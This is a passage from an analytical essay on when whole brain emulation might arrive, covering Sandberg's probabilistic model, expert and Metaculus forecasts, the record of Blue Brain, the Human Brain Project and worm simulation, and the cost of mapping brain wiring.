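| Median arrival | 2064 | 2059 | 2115 |
| Quartiles | 2053 and 2080 | 2047 and 2074 | 2101 and 2129 |
| Hardware never suffices | 20% | 51% | Cannot happen |
| Hardware arrives last | 56% | 32% | Usually |
| Neuroscience arrives last | 35% | 51% | Less often |
| Scanning arrives last | 8% | 17% | Less often |

With the older data, neuroscience replaces hardware as the usual last arrival, mostly because of how the shares are counted. Hardware arrives last in 32% of runs with these data but never arrives in 51%, so the shares can only refer to the runs that succeed. If the same is true of the main run, hardware either arrives last or never suffices in about 65% of all runs (20% plus 56% of the remaining 80%), compared with about 67% with the older data. Hardware is therefore an obstacle about equally often in both versions, but with the older data more of the runs it obstructs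 fail and are left out of the shares.

The same effect helps explain the earlier median. With the older data, the curves level off at least ten billion times lower by 2100, which turns many late successes into failures, so a higher proportion of the remaining successes are early. Some sources also cite 2059 by itself as Sandberg's estimate, because he used Nordhaus's data in the first two versions of the paper.

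Robin Hanson criticised one of those early versions in *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He mainly objected that the S-shaped curve makes the cost of computing approach a permanent floor by about 2040. He could believe that progress would slow, but he found it very implausible that artificial computing would permanently stop getting cheaper while it still cost far more than a biological brain. He also objected that the budget never grows, as if the economy had stopped growing too.

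The exponential run answers the first objection because, without a floor, hardware always becomes sufficient eventually. But a single exponential fitted to the whole history of computing rises more slowly than the recent trend, so the median is much later, at 2115. Sandberg writes that the alternative datasets and curves don't drastically change his conclusions. That may be fair for his broader point, that the chance of emulation can go from negligible to substantial within a few decades, but it is hard to accept for the date, which shifts by half a century depending on the curve.

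The fitted S-curves are a weak basis for the model's results. In the main run, the 90% range for computing power per dollar in 2100 spans about 37 orders of magnitude. Data from the rising part of an S-curve contain very little information about where it will level off, and the 20% failure rate depends on that level. Sandberg describes the model as mostly a way of combining his own guesses.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) mistakenly attribute "approximately 50 percent probability of WBE by 2064" to the 2008 roadmap. The roadmap contains no such estimate. It comes from a separate working paper that Sandberg published alone in 2014, so the mistake makes the number look like the product of an expert workshop. The 50% figure also assumes that emulation is eventually achieved,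 a condition the RAND report omits. Without that assumption, the probability is 40%.

### The inputs in 2026

The roadmap's computing requirement for level 5 now looks too high. It assumes 10¹⁵ compartments, or about 10,000 per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues use five per neuron in their moderately detailed scenario, and estimate that a human emulation of that kind would need a cluster close in capability to Colossus, the AI supercomputer that xAI built in Tennessee. With 86 billion neurons, that is about 2,300 times fewer compartments than in the roadmap, which brings the hardware date forward by 12 to 21 years at the roadmap's rates of progress. Nobody knows whether five compartments per neuron are enough, but the difference shows how much the computing requirement can vary within level 5.

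Sandberg's budget limit is also out of date. AI companies now spend several billion dollars on a single cluster, and an emulation project might rent one instead of building its own. At recent rates of progress, a tenfold increase in the budget lets a project afford the necessary hardware about four years earlier.

Limits on data movement push the hardware date back. Sandberg modelled only processing speed, on the reasonable assumption that storage would be big enough well before processors were fast enough. But a brain model also has to move data constantly between memory and processors, and from one processor to another. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, data movement is now the main hardware constraint, and it is improving much more slowly than processing speed. Memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold every two years, and bandwidth between processors 1.4-fold. At those rates, a tenfold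 gain takes about 10 years for memory bandwidth and 14 for bandwidth between processors, compared with 4.2 for processing speed. A project that needed a thousandfold gain would wait about 13 years for processing speed and about 41 for bandwidth between processors.

The model also leaves out the cost of electricity. In most of Sandberg's runs, the first emulation uses far more power than a biological brain, and in some it uses more than the whole world's electricity production in 2010. In many of those runs, the emulation would presumably arrive later or not at all if the project had to pay for its electricity.

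Twelve of the 30 years in which research might have started have passed. Sandberg acknowledged that several large projects were already under way in 2014, so by "start" he meant a shift from small exploratory scans to an industrial effort aimed at whole brains. It is doubtful that this shift has happened yet, since Schons describes the work as still scattered across separate academic labs. If every year from 2014 to 2044 was equally likely at the outset, ruling out the years that have passed moves the average start from 2029 to about 2035. The dates for scanning and neuroscience also move six years later, while the date for hardware does not change.

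The scanning time looks optimistic even after a proper start. Sandberg chose a mean of ten years by analogy with the project to sequence the human genome. The model drops the minus sign from negative draws, which raises the true average to a little under 12 years, but the distribution still gives about a 24% chance that a successful human scan takes less than five. Five years is very little time to build the machines, scan a whole human brain and correct the results. Sandberg also set no budget for scanning, which he lists as a gap in the model. Scanning arrives last in only 8% of runs, but given these assumptions, that is weak evidence that scanning will be easy.

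The time needed for the neuroscience is the least certain input, as Sandberg himself says. Nobody can estimate how long an open scientific problem will take by comparing it with similar problems until they know what kind of problem it is, and by then much of the work is done. Researchers have become somewhat more specific about the difficulties since 2014. At the meeting described in Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), Randal Koene of the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes emulation research, pointed to errors that accumulate as a model grows and to the enormous number of parameter combinations that might fit the same data. More computing power helps with searching those combinations, but it can't replace missing measurements, especially the recordings from living brains that modellers lack most at present.

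The 56% share for hardware is probably too high. A smaller computing requirement and bigger budgets make sufficient hardware available sooner, while a late research start delays everything else. The lack of a convincing emulation of any small animal also suggests that knowledge has limited progress more than computing power has. This judgment is most likely to be wrong if a faithful emulation must simulate the brain's chemistry as well as its electrical activity. The roadmap's computing requirement would then be a thousand times higher (level 6 instead of level 5), and slow progress in moving data would make the shortfall worse.

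Whether hardware, scanning or neuroscience arrives last affects how much warning the public gets and how many emulations can be run at first, as well as the date. If hardware arrives last, researchers will already have working emulations of smaller animals and will be waiting for bigger computers, so the public will have years of warning. At first, $1 million will pay for one human emulation at most. If neuroscience arrives last, a breakthrough could come after a long period of little visible progress, with computers already more than powerful enough. In a quarter of Sandberg's runs where scanning or neuroscience came last, $1 million would pay for billions of emulations at once. He was unsure how seriously to take such extreme cases, which arise when the brain turns out to be unexpectedly simple.

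### Prerequisites the models leave out

A model that takes the latest of three dates can be badly wrong if there is a fourth requirement. Eth, Foust and Whale (2014), in *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century*, name four technologies: scanning the brain, translating the scan into a model, running the model, and simulating a body and an environment for it. The last is probably the easiest. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a convincing environment for all the senses would take several hundred trillion operations per second, a tiny fraction of what the brain itself would take.

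Eth and colleagues were more worried about a tool for gathering the data. Their four scenarios depend on whether anyone develops tiny probes that can collect large amounts of data inside a living brain, and on whether the culture around emulation becomes cooperative or competitive. They judged the most likely scenario to be one in which emulation arrives by 2063 and people use it for moderately cooperative ends. That date is within a year of Sandberg's median, but the agreement means little, because 2063 was the end of the fifty-year horizon they had set and the most likely of four scenarios can have a probability well below half.

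Three years later, Eth (2017) restated the case for probes more strongly in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*. Much of the brain's information processing happens inside cells, at scales of billionths of a metre. He argues that to model it faithfully, researchers will need to study what happens within synapses in a living brain, on a large scale. Scanning methods that destroy the brain can't capture this activity, so he thinks emulation is unlikely without nanoscale probes.

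Whether emulation needs the probes depends on how much researchers can infer from structure. If a synapse's appearance in a preserved brain is a good guide to its behaviour, they could work out the relationship on small samples of living tissue and apply it to a complete scan, and existing methods might be enough. If synapses that look alike behave differently, researchers would have to measure many more of them alive, and the model would need a separate date for the probes. Emulation arrived in 2051 in the worked example above, but if it also needed probes that weren't ready until 2060, it would arrive in 2060.

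*Will We Hit a Wall?* (Alstott, 2014) argues that emulation depends on a network of technologies, which in turn depend on others, and that most forecasts consider only a fraction of them. One of the omitted technologies may develop slowly enough to hold up the whole project. If three technologies each have an independent 80% chance of being ready by some year, the chance that all three are ready is 51%. With ten such technologies, it is 11%. Real technologies aren't independent, since more funding or better AI would speed up many of them together, so the combined chance falls less than these figures suggest. Still, adding a requirement can delay the calculated date but never bring it forward.

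At the Foresight Institute workshop, Renaud Jolivet, a neuroscientist at Maastricht University, complained that the earlier speakers had overlooked glial cells. He argued that these cells contribute to the brain's computation, and that researchers neither understand that contribution nor have computational models of it. In Sandberg's model, the work of filling these gaps would fall under neuroscience, where a single random number covers all such gaps.

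Alstott reports that people can predict bottlenecks even from noisy forecasts, provided they describe the network in detail. This is plausible for the worst bottlenecks, since a technology 40 years behind the others will stand out even if each forecast is off by ten years. Researchers could then work on the technology that is delaying the arrival date, though they would still miss any requirement that nobody had thought to list.

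### The model beside the Metaculus range

The medians are close, at 2064 for Sandberg and 2073 for Metaculus, but the Metaculus range is much wider. The middle half of Sandberg's distribution spans 27 years and ends in 2080, while the middle half of the Metaculus forecast spans 165 years and ends in 2207.

Part of the gap at the upper end comes from how Sandberg treats failed runs. If 20% of all runs never succeed, the 75th percentile of all runs is about the 94th percentile of the successful ones, which is around 2100 or later. The rest of the gap probably reflects possibilities he assumed away, mainly that the neuroscience problems take centuries to solve or can't be solved. Alstott's argument is also a reason to expect a longer tail than the model provides.

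Metaculus forecasters, however, give early emulation a higher probability than Sandberg's model does. They give about a 25% chance before 2042, while the model gives 2.4% before 2040. The model leaves out the possibility that powerful AI could speed up scanning, neuroscience and hardware development all at once. That possibility is probably the main reason anyone expects a human emulation so soon.

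## Expert estimates and how earlier predictions turned out

Specialists also estimate dates from their knowledge of the laboratory work, without a formal model. Schons based the most detailed recent schedule on conversations with more than 50 researchers and on technology trends. Its dates are much earlier than most Metaculus forecasters expect, but people in the field have given early dates before and missed them badly.

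### Schons's schedule

Schons starts with a brain of under a million neurons, most likely a larval zebrafish's, and makes his later dates conditional on success there. He describes the budgets and dates for a human emulation as optimistic.

| Brain | Date | Cost | Far end of his error bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under a million neurons | 2029–2034 | About $100 million | Not given |
| Mouse | 2030s | About $1 billion | 2040s, $10 billion |
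| Human | Late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars | Late 2090s, hundreds of billions |

For human emulation, Schons allows 20 to 50 years beyond the late 2040s if things go worse than he hopes, which would put it between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. His full range therefore runs from the late 2040s to the late 2090s. Because he allows only for delays, the late 2040s are closer to his earliest plausible date than to a median. The Metaculus median of 2073 is near the middle of his range, and Sandberg's 2064 is also inside it. Schons gives no probabilities for the dates or for success with the small brain, so it is unclear how likely he thinks it is that emulation arrives after 2100 or never.

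His finishing line is a generic human brain that runs in a virtual body and behaves indistinguishably from a biological one.

The optimistic schedule gives researchers only about five years to get from the small brain in 2034 to a mouse brain, then about ten for the even larger step to a human one. Schons estimates that the first human wiring map alone would cost about $100 billion at today's equipment prices, more than he allows for the entire emulation. His late-2040s date therefore assumes that mapping becomes several times cheaper.

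He doesn't rely on AI to make up the time. Much of the work involves handling biological tissue, at a pace set by chemistry and physics, and he doubts that gains from AI would multiply across dozens of sequential steps. Someone who agreed with him about everything except AI could reasonably choose a much earlier date.

### Dates from the 2023 workshop

About thirty researchers attended the Foresight Institute's workshop near Oxford in May 2023. They informally polled one another on when AGI would arrive, but the institute reports no such poll on emulation. The emulation dates in its report come from individual speakers and working groups, whose estimates differed widely.

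Robert McIntyre, of the brain-preservation company Nectome, discussed uploading a human brain within five years (by 2028). He thought transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models, could learn to interpret the brain's structure, and that researchers should practise on simpler brains first. He talked about the upload having memories from before and after the procedure, so he seems to have given the earliest date for the most demanding version of emulation. He also thought a team could scan every synapse in a human brain within a year for less than $100 million, about a thousandth of Schons's figure for the first human wiring map.

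At the other extreme, a working group on glial cells and signals that bypass synapses expected a complete model of the brain to take 50 years. That would be 2073, which happens to match the Metaculus median. Hanson suggested that an age of emulations could begin in the next century. David Dalrymple, then at Oxford, presented an uploading plan that assumed advanced AI was ten years away. He worked backwards from that deadline, so the ten years are not a forecast of when uploading will happen.

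McIntyre and the glial group disagreed mainly about what a model must contain. Faster scanning doesn't bring emulation much closer if the model also needs cell types and signals that nobody can yet simulate.

### The digital-minds survey

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including AI researchers, philosophers, professional forecasters and specialists in digital minds. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked respondents to consider only systems whose lives could go roughly as well or as badly as a human's. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that such a system would exist by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

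These dates are for any conscious computer, not just an emulation. Caviola and Saad asked separately what kind of system the first digital mind would be. The median answers were 50% for a machine-learning system, 15% for a brain simulation, 10% for something else and 20% for no digital mind ever. The average answers imply that, if a digital mind is ever created, the first has about a 23% chance of being a brain simulation.

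That is far above the 1% chance that Metaculus users give emulation of being the first route to human-level digital intelligence, but the two figures are compatible. A machine-learning system could reach human level without being conscious, and a later emulation might then still be the first digital mind. Respondents rated brain simulations as more likely than machine-learning systems to be capable of experience in principle (88% versus 70%), and 89% of them thought it unlikely that digital minds would arrive before AGI.

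Respondents who expected brain simulation to come late pointed to the money going into machine learning and to the poor record of brain-simulation projects. One mentioned the Human Brain Project, which grew partly out of Blue Brain, an earlier Swiss project. The neuroscientist Henry Markram led both.

### Markram's ten years

In July 2009 Markram said at the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford that it was "not impossible to build a brain" and that "we can do it within 10 years". He said that if the work succeeded, his team would send a hologram to talk to the audience. Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* quoted him as promising a "human brain". The transcript of his talk, *A brain in a supercomputer* (2009), doesn't include the word "human" in that sentence, but the press didn't distort his meaning. He had opened by saying his mission was to model the human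 brain, and a model that could address an audience would have to be at least a working model of a generic human brain.

At the time, Blue Brain had a model of a small piece of rodent cortex with about 10,000 neurons. Markram said that simulating each neuron took about one laptop's worth of computing. A human brain has 8.6 million times as many neurons as that model. Even on the 2008 roadmap's optimistic trend, computing power per dollar would grow only about 500-fold in ten years, so he would have needed about 17,000 times the budget or a much simpler model of each neuron.

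Missing data was a bigger problem than computing power. Markram told the audience that simulating the cortex required "only a handful of equations" and a very big computer. But the equations describe how a neuron behaves only once a modeller knows its properties and connections, and nobody had measured those across a human brain. Blue Brain catalogued sample neurons, worked out rules for how they tend to connect, and used them to build a typical circuit. Such a circuit can be useful for studying cortex, but it doesn't reproduce the wiring of any actual brain.

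Ten years later to the day, *The Human Brain Project Hasn't Lived Up to Its Promise* (2019) reported, "He did not succeed." Blue Brain continued until the end of 2024, by which time its goal had changed. Its *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* describes the planned result as a reference model of a mouse brain, built from "what we know and can infer today", along with an open platform for other researchers. The project considers its mission complete because it developed the main algorithms for building digital copies of brains. According to its *Press Resources*, it modelled 70 million neurons, about as many as a mouse has, and 88 billion synapses. That is a large technical achievement, but a model with inferred wiring falls short of an emulation, and the brain it models is a mouse's, not a human's.

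### The Human Brain Project

Markram made a similar promise for the European Union's Human Brain Project, which began in October 2013. He said it would reconstruct and simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* (2023) reports that the project ended after ten years without doing so. It involved about 500 scientists and received €607 million of a promised €1 billion. The EU contributed about €406 million, and partners contributed the rest.

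In 2014, within a year of the project's start, Markram and the two other members of its executive committee cut a large part of the research on cognitive neuroscience, and 18 laboratories left. More than 150 scientists signed a letter of protest to the European Commission, and Scientific American reports that the letter quickly gathered over 800 signatures. In February 2015 the project's board voted to replace the three-person committee with a larger one.

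A mediation committee told the Human Brain Project to choose concrete goals that it could reach in the time available. The project then put much of its effort into EBRAINS, a shared platform of brain data, models and computing tools. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), an evaluation for the European Commission, reports that the project exceeded nine of its 15 performance targets, particularly those that counted the institutions using EBRAINS or contributing to it. Those targets don't measure progress towards emulating a brain.

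The project did produce useful science. Its researchers built a detailed atlas of about 200 brain regions and a model of part of the hippocampus with about 5 million neurons. They also began a 356-patient trial to test whether personalised brain models can help surgeons find where epileptic seizures start. Pipa and colleagues generally admire the project, but on its original aim they conclude that connecting the brain's smallest scales to behaviour is "still in its early phase".

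Nautilus' *The Big Problem with Big Science Ventures* describes the project's method as "bottom up". Researchers would put as much detailed data as possible into a computer and see what emerged. This resembles Sandberg and Bostrom's hypothesis that emulation can succeed without a theory of how thought arises. The project's failure is weak evidence against that hypothesis at best, because the project never had the full inventory of a human brain that the hypothesis requires. The failure shows much more clearly that a large budget and a supercomputer can't make up for missing measurements.

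Ambitious promises can also help a project win money. Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist who was not involved, doubted that the EU would have funded the Human Brain Project without "some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal". If he is right, Markram's dates were partly a sales pitch, which makes them weaker evidence of what neuroscientists believed. Many neuroscientists were sceptical from the start.

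The missed goal may also have delayed emulation. Participants in the Foresight workshop thought the project had damaged the field's credibility, and one respondent to Caviola and Saad's survey thought funding for large brain simulations was now harder to find.

### The worm that nobody has uploaded

The worm *C. elegans* was supposed to be the easy case, with only 302 neurons and a connectome published in 1986. In *Whole Brain Emulation and Nematodes* (November 2011), Jeff Kaufman, writing as jefftk, reviewed the attempts to simulate the worm and asked people in the field what they expected.

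Earlier simulation projects had a poor record. One from the late 1990s seems never to have published a paper on its simulation, and a second apparently stopped after an initial report. Around 2004 a group at Hiroshima University built a simulated worm that backed away when something touched its head. But the group didn't know the strengths of the worm's neural connections, so it used machine learning to find values that produced the right movement. Many different sets of values might do that, so the result revealed little about how a real worm's nervous system works.

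Dalrymple, then at MIT, told Kaufman that he expected to finish emulating the worm in two to three years and would be "Extremely Suprised" if the problem were still open in 2020. He admitted elsewhere that this was probably the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take. Kaufman, who wasn't working on the problem himself, guessed about ten years. Both dates have passed, and Kaufman has since acknowledged that progress was far too slow to meet his.

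In *We Haven't Uploaded Worms* (2014), Kaufman proposed a test for successful emulation. An experimenter would train two groups of worms to respond to the same stimulus in opposite ways, then scan them and run the models. Each simulated worm should respond as its original had learned to, and should be able to learn something similar. This test is much stricter than requiring realistic movement, because the model has to reproduce what an individual worm learned from experience.

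Dalrymple was wrong about the date but largely right about what made the problem hard. He compared a connectome to a circuit diagram that shows the wires but not the component symbols. To fill in the components, he wanted to stimulate individual neurons thousands of times and record how the rest of the network responded. Kenneth Hayworth, a brain-scanning researcher, similarly told Kaufman that for many of the worm's synapses, nobody even knew whether they excited or inhibited the next neuron. Fifteen years later, Schons still considers missing data of this kind the central obstacle. Even the best recordings capture only about half of the worm's neurons, and only while researchers hold it still.

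Forecasters can identify what is missing and still badly misjudge how long it will take to get. Dalrymple thought that new optical tools for controlling and reading neurons had made it feasible to collect the data. The tools improved, but a crawling worm bends and twists too fast for current software to follow every cell.

### How much the failures should count

Kaufman also used the work on worms to estimate when humans might be uploaded. He added the 15 years already spent to the ten he expected the worm still to take, for a total of 25. He guessed that a human would require 100 times as much discovery, or 2,500 years, but that success with worms would attract enough people to speed up the work tenfold, reducing the total to 250 years. He concluded that nobody would be uploaded this century.

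The method is a useful check on enthusiasm, but it accounts poorly for new tools. Every year without a finished worm adds ten years to the human estimate, even if researchers spend that year building instruments that make both problems easier. If the worm were finished in 2031, the method would give 350 years for a human. The result also depends entirely on the factors of 100 and ten, which are guesses.

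Hayworth argued in 2011 that well-studied parts of mammalian brains, such as the retina, might be easier to emulate than the worm's brain despite having more cells, because researchers knew more about how their synapses behave. Stephen Larson of OpenWorm, an open-source effort to simulate the worm, disagreed, since the worm had a complete connectome and the retina did not. When a neuroscientist who studies the worm later cited it as evidence against uploading, Hayworth replied in *Ken Hayworth’s personal response to MIT Technology Review article* that failing to simulate the worm so far doesn't show that it is impossible. That is a fair point about whether emulation is possible, but it doesn't help much in predicting when it will happen, because researchers lack the same kinds of data for larger brains too.

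Estimates can change quickly when tools improve. In 2023 a report from the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that correcting errors in the traced neurons of a mouse connectome would cost $7–21 billion, and human emulation struck Schons as absurd. By 2026 new methods of imaging and tracing had convinced him that a first mouse connectome might cost between $100 million and a few hundred million dollars in total. Nobody has mapped a mouse brain at that price, so the lower figure is still a forecast. Still, anyone who extrapolates from the failures of the 2010s needs a reason to think cheaper mapping won't matter.

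There is also reason to distrust forecasts by the people who know the tools best, because they are often forecasting their own projects. Of the two predictions made in 2011 for the worm, the shorter came from Dalrymple, who was doing the work. Dalrymple predicted two to three years, but it will have taken at least 15, which is at least five times as long. Multiplying Schons's estimate of roughly 22 years by five would put the first human emulation after 2130. One wrong forecast is not enough to justify that correction, but it does make the late end of Schons's range more credible than the early end.

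Specialists may also be more optimistic because they chose the field. In Caviola and Saad's survey, the median digital-minds researcher gave a 50.5% chance of a digital mind by 2040, whereas the median professional forecaster gave 15%. There were only seven forecasters, and the question was about consciousness in any computer, but a gap that large suggests the choice of experts can affect an estimate as much as the evidence they have seen. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who think digital minds are likely or important.

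The specialists' views are also not independent. At least six people who attended the Foresight workshop, including Sandberg, Hayworth and Zanichelli, also appear in the acknowledgements of Schons's essay. Researchers in a field this small read one another's drafts and hear the same talks, so agreement among their estimates is much weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be. Most neuroscientists are outside this group and, according to the Foresight Institute, remain sceptical of emulation, but they rarely publish dates to average with the others.

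Schons's schedule can at least be checked early. He expects an accurate, well-validated model of a brain with under a million neurons by 2034 at the latest, if the work is funded. Missing that date despite adequate funding would be strong evidence against his later dates, but missing it for lack of money would be only weak evidence about whether he was right on the science.

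## Progress in mapping the brain's wiring

The largest brain mapped in full is a male fruit fly's. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) reports that the map, which covers the brain and nerve cord, contains more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. Schons's schedule assumes that researchers can go from this map to one of a human brain within a few decades, at a price somebody will pay. Whether they can depends largely on the cost of tracing one neuron and the time needed to image a cubic millimetre of tissue. Researchers have published enough figures on both to attempt an extrapolation.

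### From a preserved brain to a wiring diagram

Researchers pump preserving chemicals through an animal's brain as they kill the animal. They then remove the brain and stain it, usually with osmium or another heavy metal, so that cell membranes stand out in the images. The images have to be extremely sharp because the thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's signals to other cells, are about 50 nanometres wide, and the gap between two neurons at a synapse is 20–30 nanometres. An ordinary light microscope blurs anything smaller than about 250 nanometres, so most connectomes come from electron microscopes. Researchers aim for voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 10–20 nanometres on each side.

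Some electron microscopes send a beam through slices 30–100 nanometres thick. Others scan the surface of a block, shave off a thin layer and scan again. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the fastest microscopes split the beam into 91 smaller beams and can record up to 3.6 billion voxels a second in bursts. Averaged over a year, including downtime and sample changes, the rate is closer to 100–200 million voxels a second.

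The software that traces neurons through the images sometimes joins two neurons into one (a false merge) or breaks one neuron into pieces (a false split). *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain* describes how people corrected these mistakes in a map of about half a fly's brain. Proofreaders first looked for oddly shaped neurons, which might be two cells merged, and separated the false merges they found. They then joined the largest loose pieces, partly by following the software's suggestions.

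Even rare tracing mistakes add up because axons are long. A one-millimetre axon passes through 50,000 images if each covers 20 nanometres of depth. If the software has a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing the axon at each image, it will lose a one-millimetre axon about 39% of the time and a ten-millimetre axon more than 99% of the time. A missing or damaged slice makes mistakes more likely, because the software has to guess which pieces on either side belong together.

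### What each method shows and misses

Electron microscopes record the shape of every cell but very little of its chemistry. The images rarely show which receptors a synapse has or which ion channels line a neuron's membrane, and a modeller needs that information to set the model's parameters. Gap junctions are also hard to find in these images because they are only about two nanometres wide.

Expansion microscopy enlarges brain tissue so that a light microscope can resolve details that would otherwise be too small. Researchers embed a thin piece of brain in a gel, treat the tissue so that it can stretch, and add water. The gel swells and stretches the tissue in every direction. Routine methods expand it 4- to 16-fold in length, and newer ones reach 24-fold or more. After a 16-fold expansion, a 20-nanometre feature is 320 nanometres wide, which is large enough for a light microscope to resolve.

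In 2025 a team used a version of expansion microscopy called LICONN to trace all the neurons in tiny samples of mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues rate its accuracy as comparable to that of the best electron microscopy. The team also labelled proteins that distinguish excitatory synapses from inhibitory ones, and another that marks gap junctions between non-neuronal cells called astrocytes. These labels supply much of the chemical information that electron microscopes miss. But the microscope took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre.

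Collins, Huffman and Koene (2024) warn in *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* that the gel can distort tissue over long distances and tear when people handle it, and that the labels don't always mark cell boundaries evenly. A human brain expanded 24-fold could be more than 3.5 metres long, so researchers would have to cut it up before expanding it and match the pieces afterwards. They can currently label about 20 kinds of protein in expanded tissue, but Schons says an accurate model of a neuron might need hundreds of molecular labels.

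X-ray imaging is less mature. X-rays pass through several millimetres of tissue, so researchers need far fewer slices, but they need time at a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator in high demand. An Asia-Pacific collaboration called SYNAPSE plans to image a whole human brain this way and has reached one cubic millimetre a minute. At that speed, imaging a human brain would take a little over two years. However, SYNAPSE's target resolution is 300 nanometres, enough to show cells and long-distance fibres but not synapses. Other groups have imaged single synapses with X-rays, but far too slowly for a whole brain.

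DNA barcoding would replace most of the imaging with genetic sequencing. A virus gives each neuron its own short sequence of DNA or RNA, and researchers look for that sequence elsewhere in the brain. In a single experiment, they can already trace more than 100,000 neurons to the regions they reach. They can still map individual connections for only a few hundred neurons, because getting the barcodes to the synapses and reading them there is hard.

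### The brains mapped so far

| Animal | Published | Extent of the map | Proofreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 1986 | Whole nervous system, 302 neurons | Traced entirely by hand |
| Fruit fly, female | 2020 | About half the brain, 25,000 neurons | Finished |
| Fruit fly, female | 2024 | Whole brain, 140,000 neurons | Finished |
| Fruit fly, male | 2026 | Brain and nerve cord, 166,000 neurons | Finished |
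| Larval zebrafish | Preliminary release | Whole brain | Under way |
| Human | 2024 | 1 mm³ of cortex, about 16,000 neurons | 104 cells at first release |
| Mouse | 2025 | 1 mm³ of cortex, about 120,000 neurons | About 2% of neurons |

The worm map combined images from several animals and, according to Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains*, took over ten years. The first map of a whole adult fly brain also took more than a decade. Scientists had 21 million images to work from, but the mapping software still made many errors. UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain* reports that proofreading took about 33 person-years, shared among volunteers and 287 researchers from more than 76 laboratories.

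For the male fly, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* reports that 29 expert proofreaders did about 44 person-years of work over three years. Assuming 2,000 working hours in a year, both fly projects took roughly half an hour of work per neuron. Labour per neuron hardly fell between the two, though the male fly team also covered the nerve cord and aimed for a more finished map. The paper appeared in *Cell* in September 2026, but Zanichelli and colleagues had already listed the male map as fully proofread a year earlier.

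Even a finished map has pieces missing. In 2026 another group published a female fly's brain and nerve cord in *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*. Its proofreaders worked through loose fragments in order of size, but only those with more than 100 outgoing synaptic links. In *Autoproof*, Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) used software to attach 200,000 leftover fragments to their neurons in the male fly, which would have taken a person about four years. This raised the share of connections assigned to a neuron by only 1.3 percentage points. Small gaps like these probably don't matter for most research on flies, but nobody knows whether they matter for an emulation.

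The larval zebrafish brain will probably be the next to be fully mapped. Schons expected its full connectome in 2026, but in September of that year Januszewski and Jain still described the fully proofread map as "upcoming". By then, Google had released Fish Fire&Wire, a preliminary dataset that combines neural activity and wiring from the same fish, and was preparing a paper with Harvard on the structure and molecular cell types of an entire zebrafish brain. Schons estimates that recording and mapping a fish this way has cost more than $10 million since 2019, though he expects later fish to be much cheaper.

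For mammals, the best map of wiring and activity together covers a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. Software has found 523 million synapses in it, but by 2025 people had fully proofread only about 1,700 of its neurons. The US National Institutes of Health started a larger programme, BRAIN CONNECTS, in 2023. According to Schons, it aims to scan about one-thirtieth of a mouse brain, or roughly 17 cubic millimetres, by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. Zanichelli and colleagues give the current targets as 10 cubic millimetres, or 2–3% of the brain, so the programme may scan somewhat less than Schons's figure. The mouse work was still in progress in September 2026. Google, which is involved, compares it to the early Human Genome Project, when scientists spent years on a small part of the genome while they improved their tools.

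Some leading researchers have no plans to map bigger brains. Davi Bock, whose laboratory took the 21 million fly images, told The Transmitter (*Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology*, 2026) that he next wants to build a service to help biologists who don't have the equipment do smaller comparative studies. That may well be better for biology, but it means progress in connectomics as a whole doesn't translate directly into progress towards a human map.

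### Why a mouse looked unaffordable in 2023

In 2023, the Wellcome Trust estimated that proofreading a mouse connectome would cost $7–21 billion, far more than the $200–300 million for imaging it. Twenty electron microscopes would run for about five years and produce around 500 petabytes of images. The whole project could last up to 17 years.

According to Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics*, proofreading would take about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time. E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit trying to automate the work, adapted this estimate, adding $400 million a year for two years to align the images and trace the neurons by computer. With this addition, proofreading makes up 86–95% of the total cost.

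Progress was slow mainly because microscopes and software improved faster than people could check the results. Larger samples gave proofreaders more neurons to check, and mammalian neurons are much harder to correct than fly neurons. Schons writes that a fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes to proofread, while a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. Mouse neurons are larger and have many more branches, and the software has many more chances to make a mistake along their long, thin axons.

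The Wellcome estimate may have been too low. It works out to 100,000 person-years for 70 million neurons, or about three hours per neuron, close to the 3.5 hours that experts spent per neuron on the human sample. At 40 hours per neuron, the total would be 1.4 million person-years. Forty hours is surely too high for an average, because the figure comes from pyramidal cells, which are among the hardest to trace. But it covers only the local part of a pyramidal cell's axon, and a complete map would have to follow the axon across the whole brain.

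### What changed

In 2025, Google's PATHFINDER automated much of the correction. It generates many possible ways of joining fragments, and a neural network scores how much each result resembles a real neuron. Google trained the network on thousands of neurons that people had already checked. On high-quality images of mouse cortex, PATHFINDER let a proofreader get through up to 84 times as much tissue per hour. At that rate, a mouse neuron that used to take 40 hours to proofread would take about 29 minutes, roughly as long as a fly neuron took in the recent fly projects.

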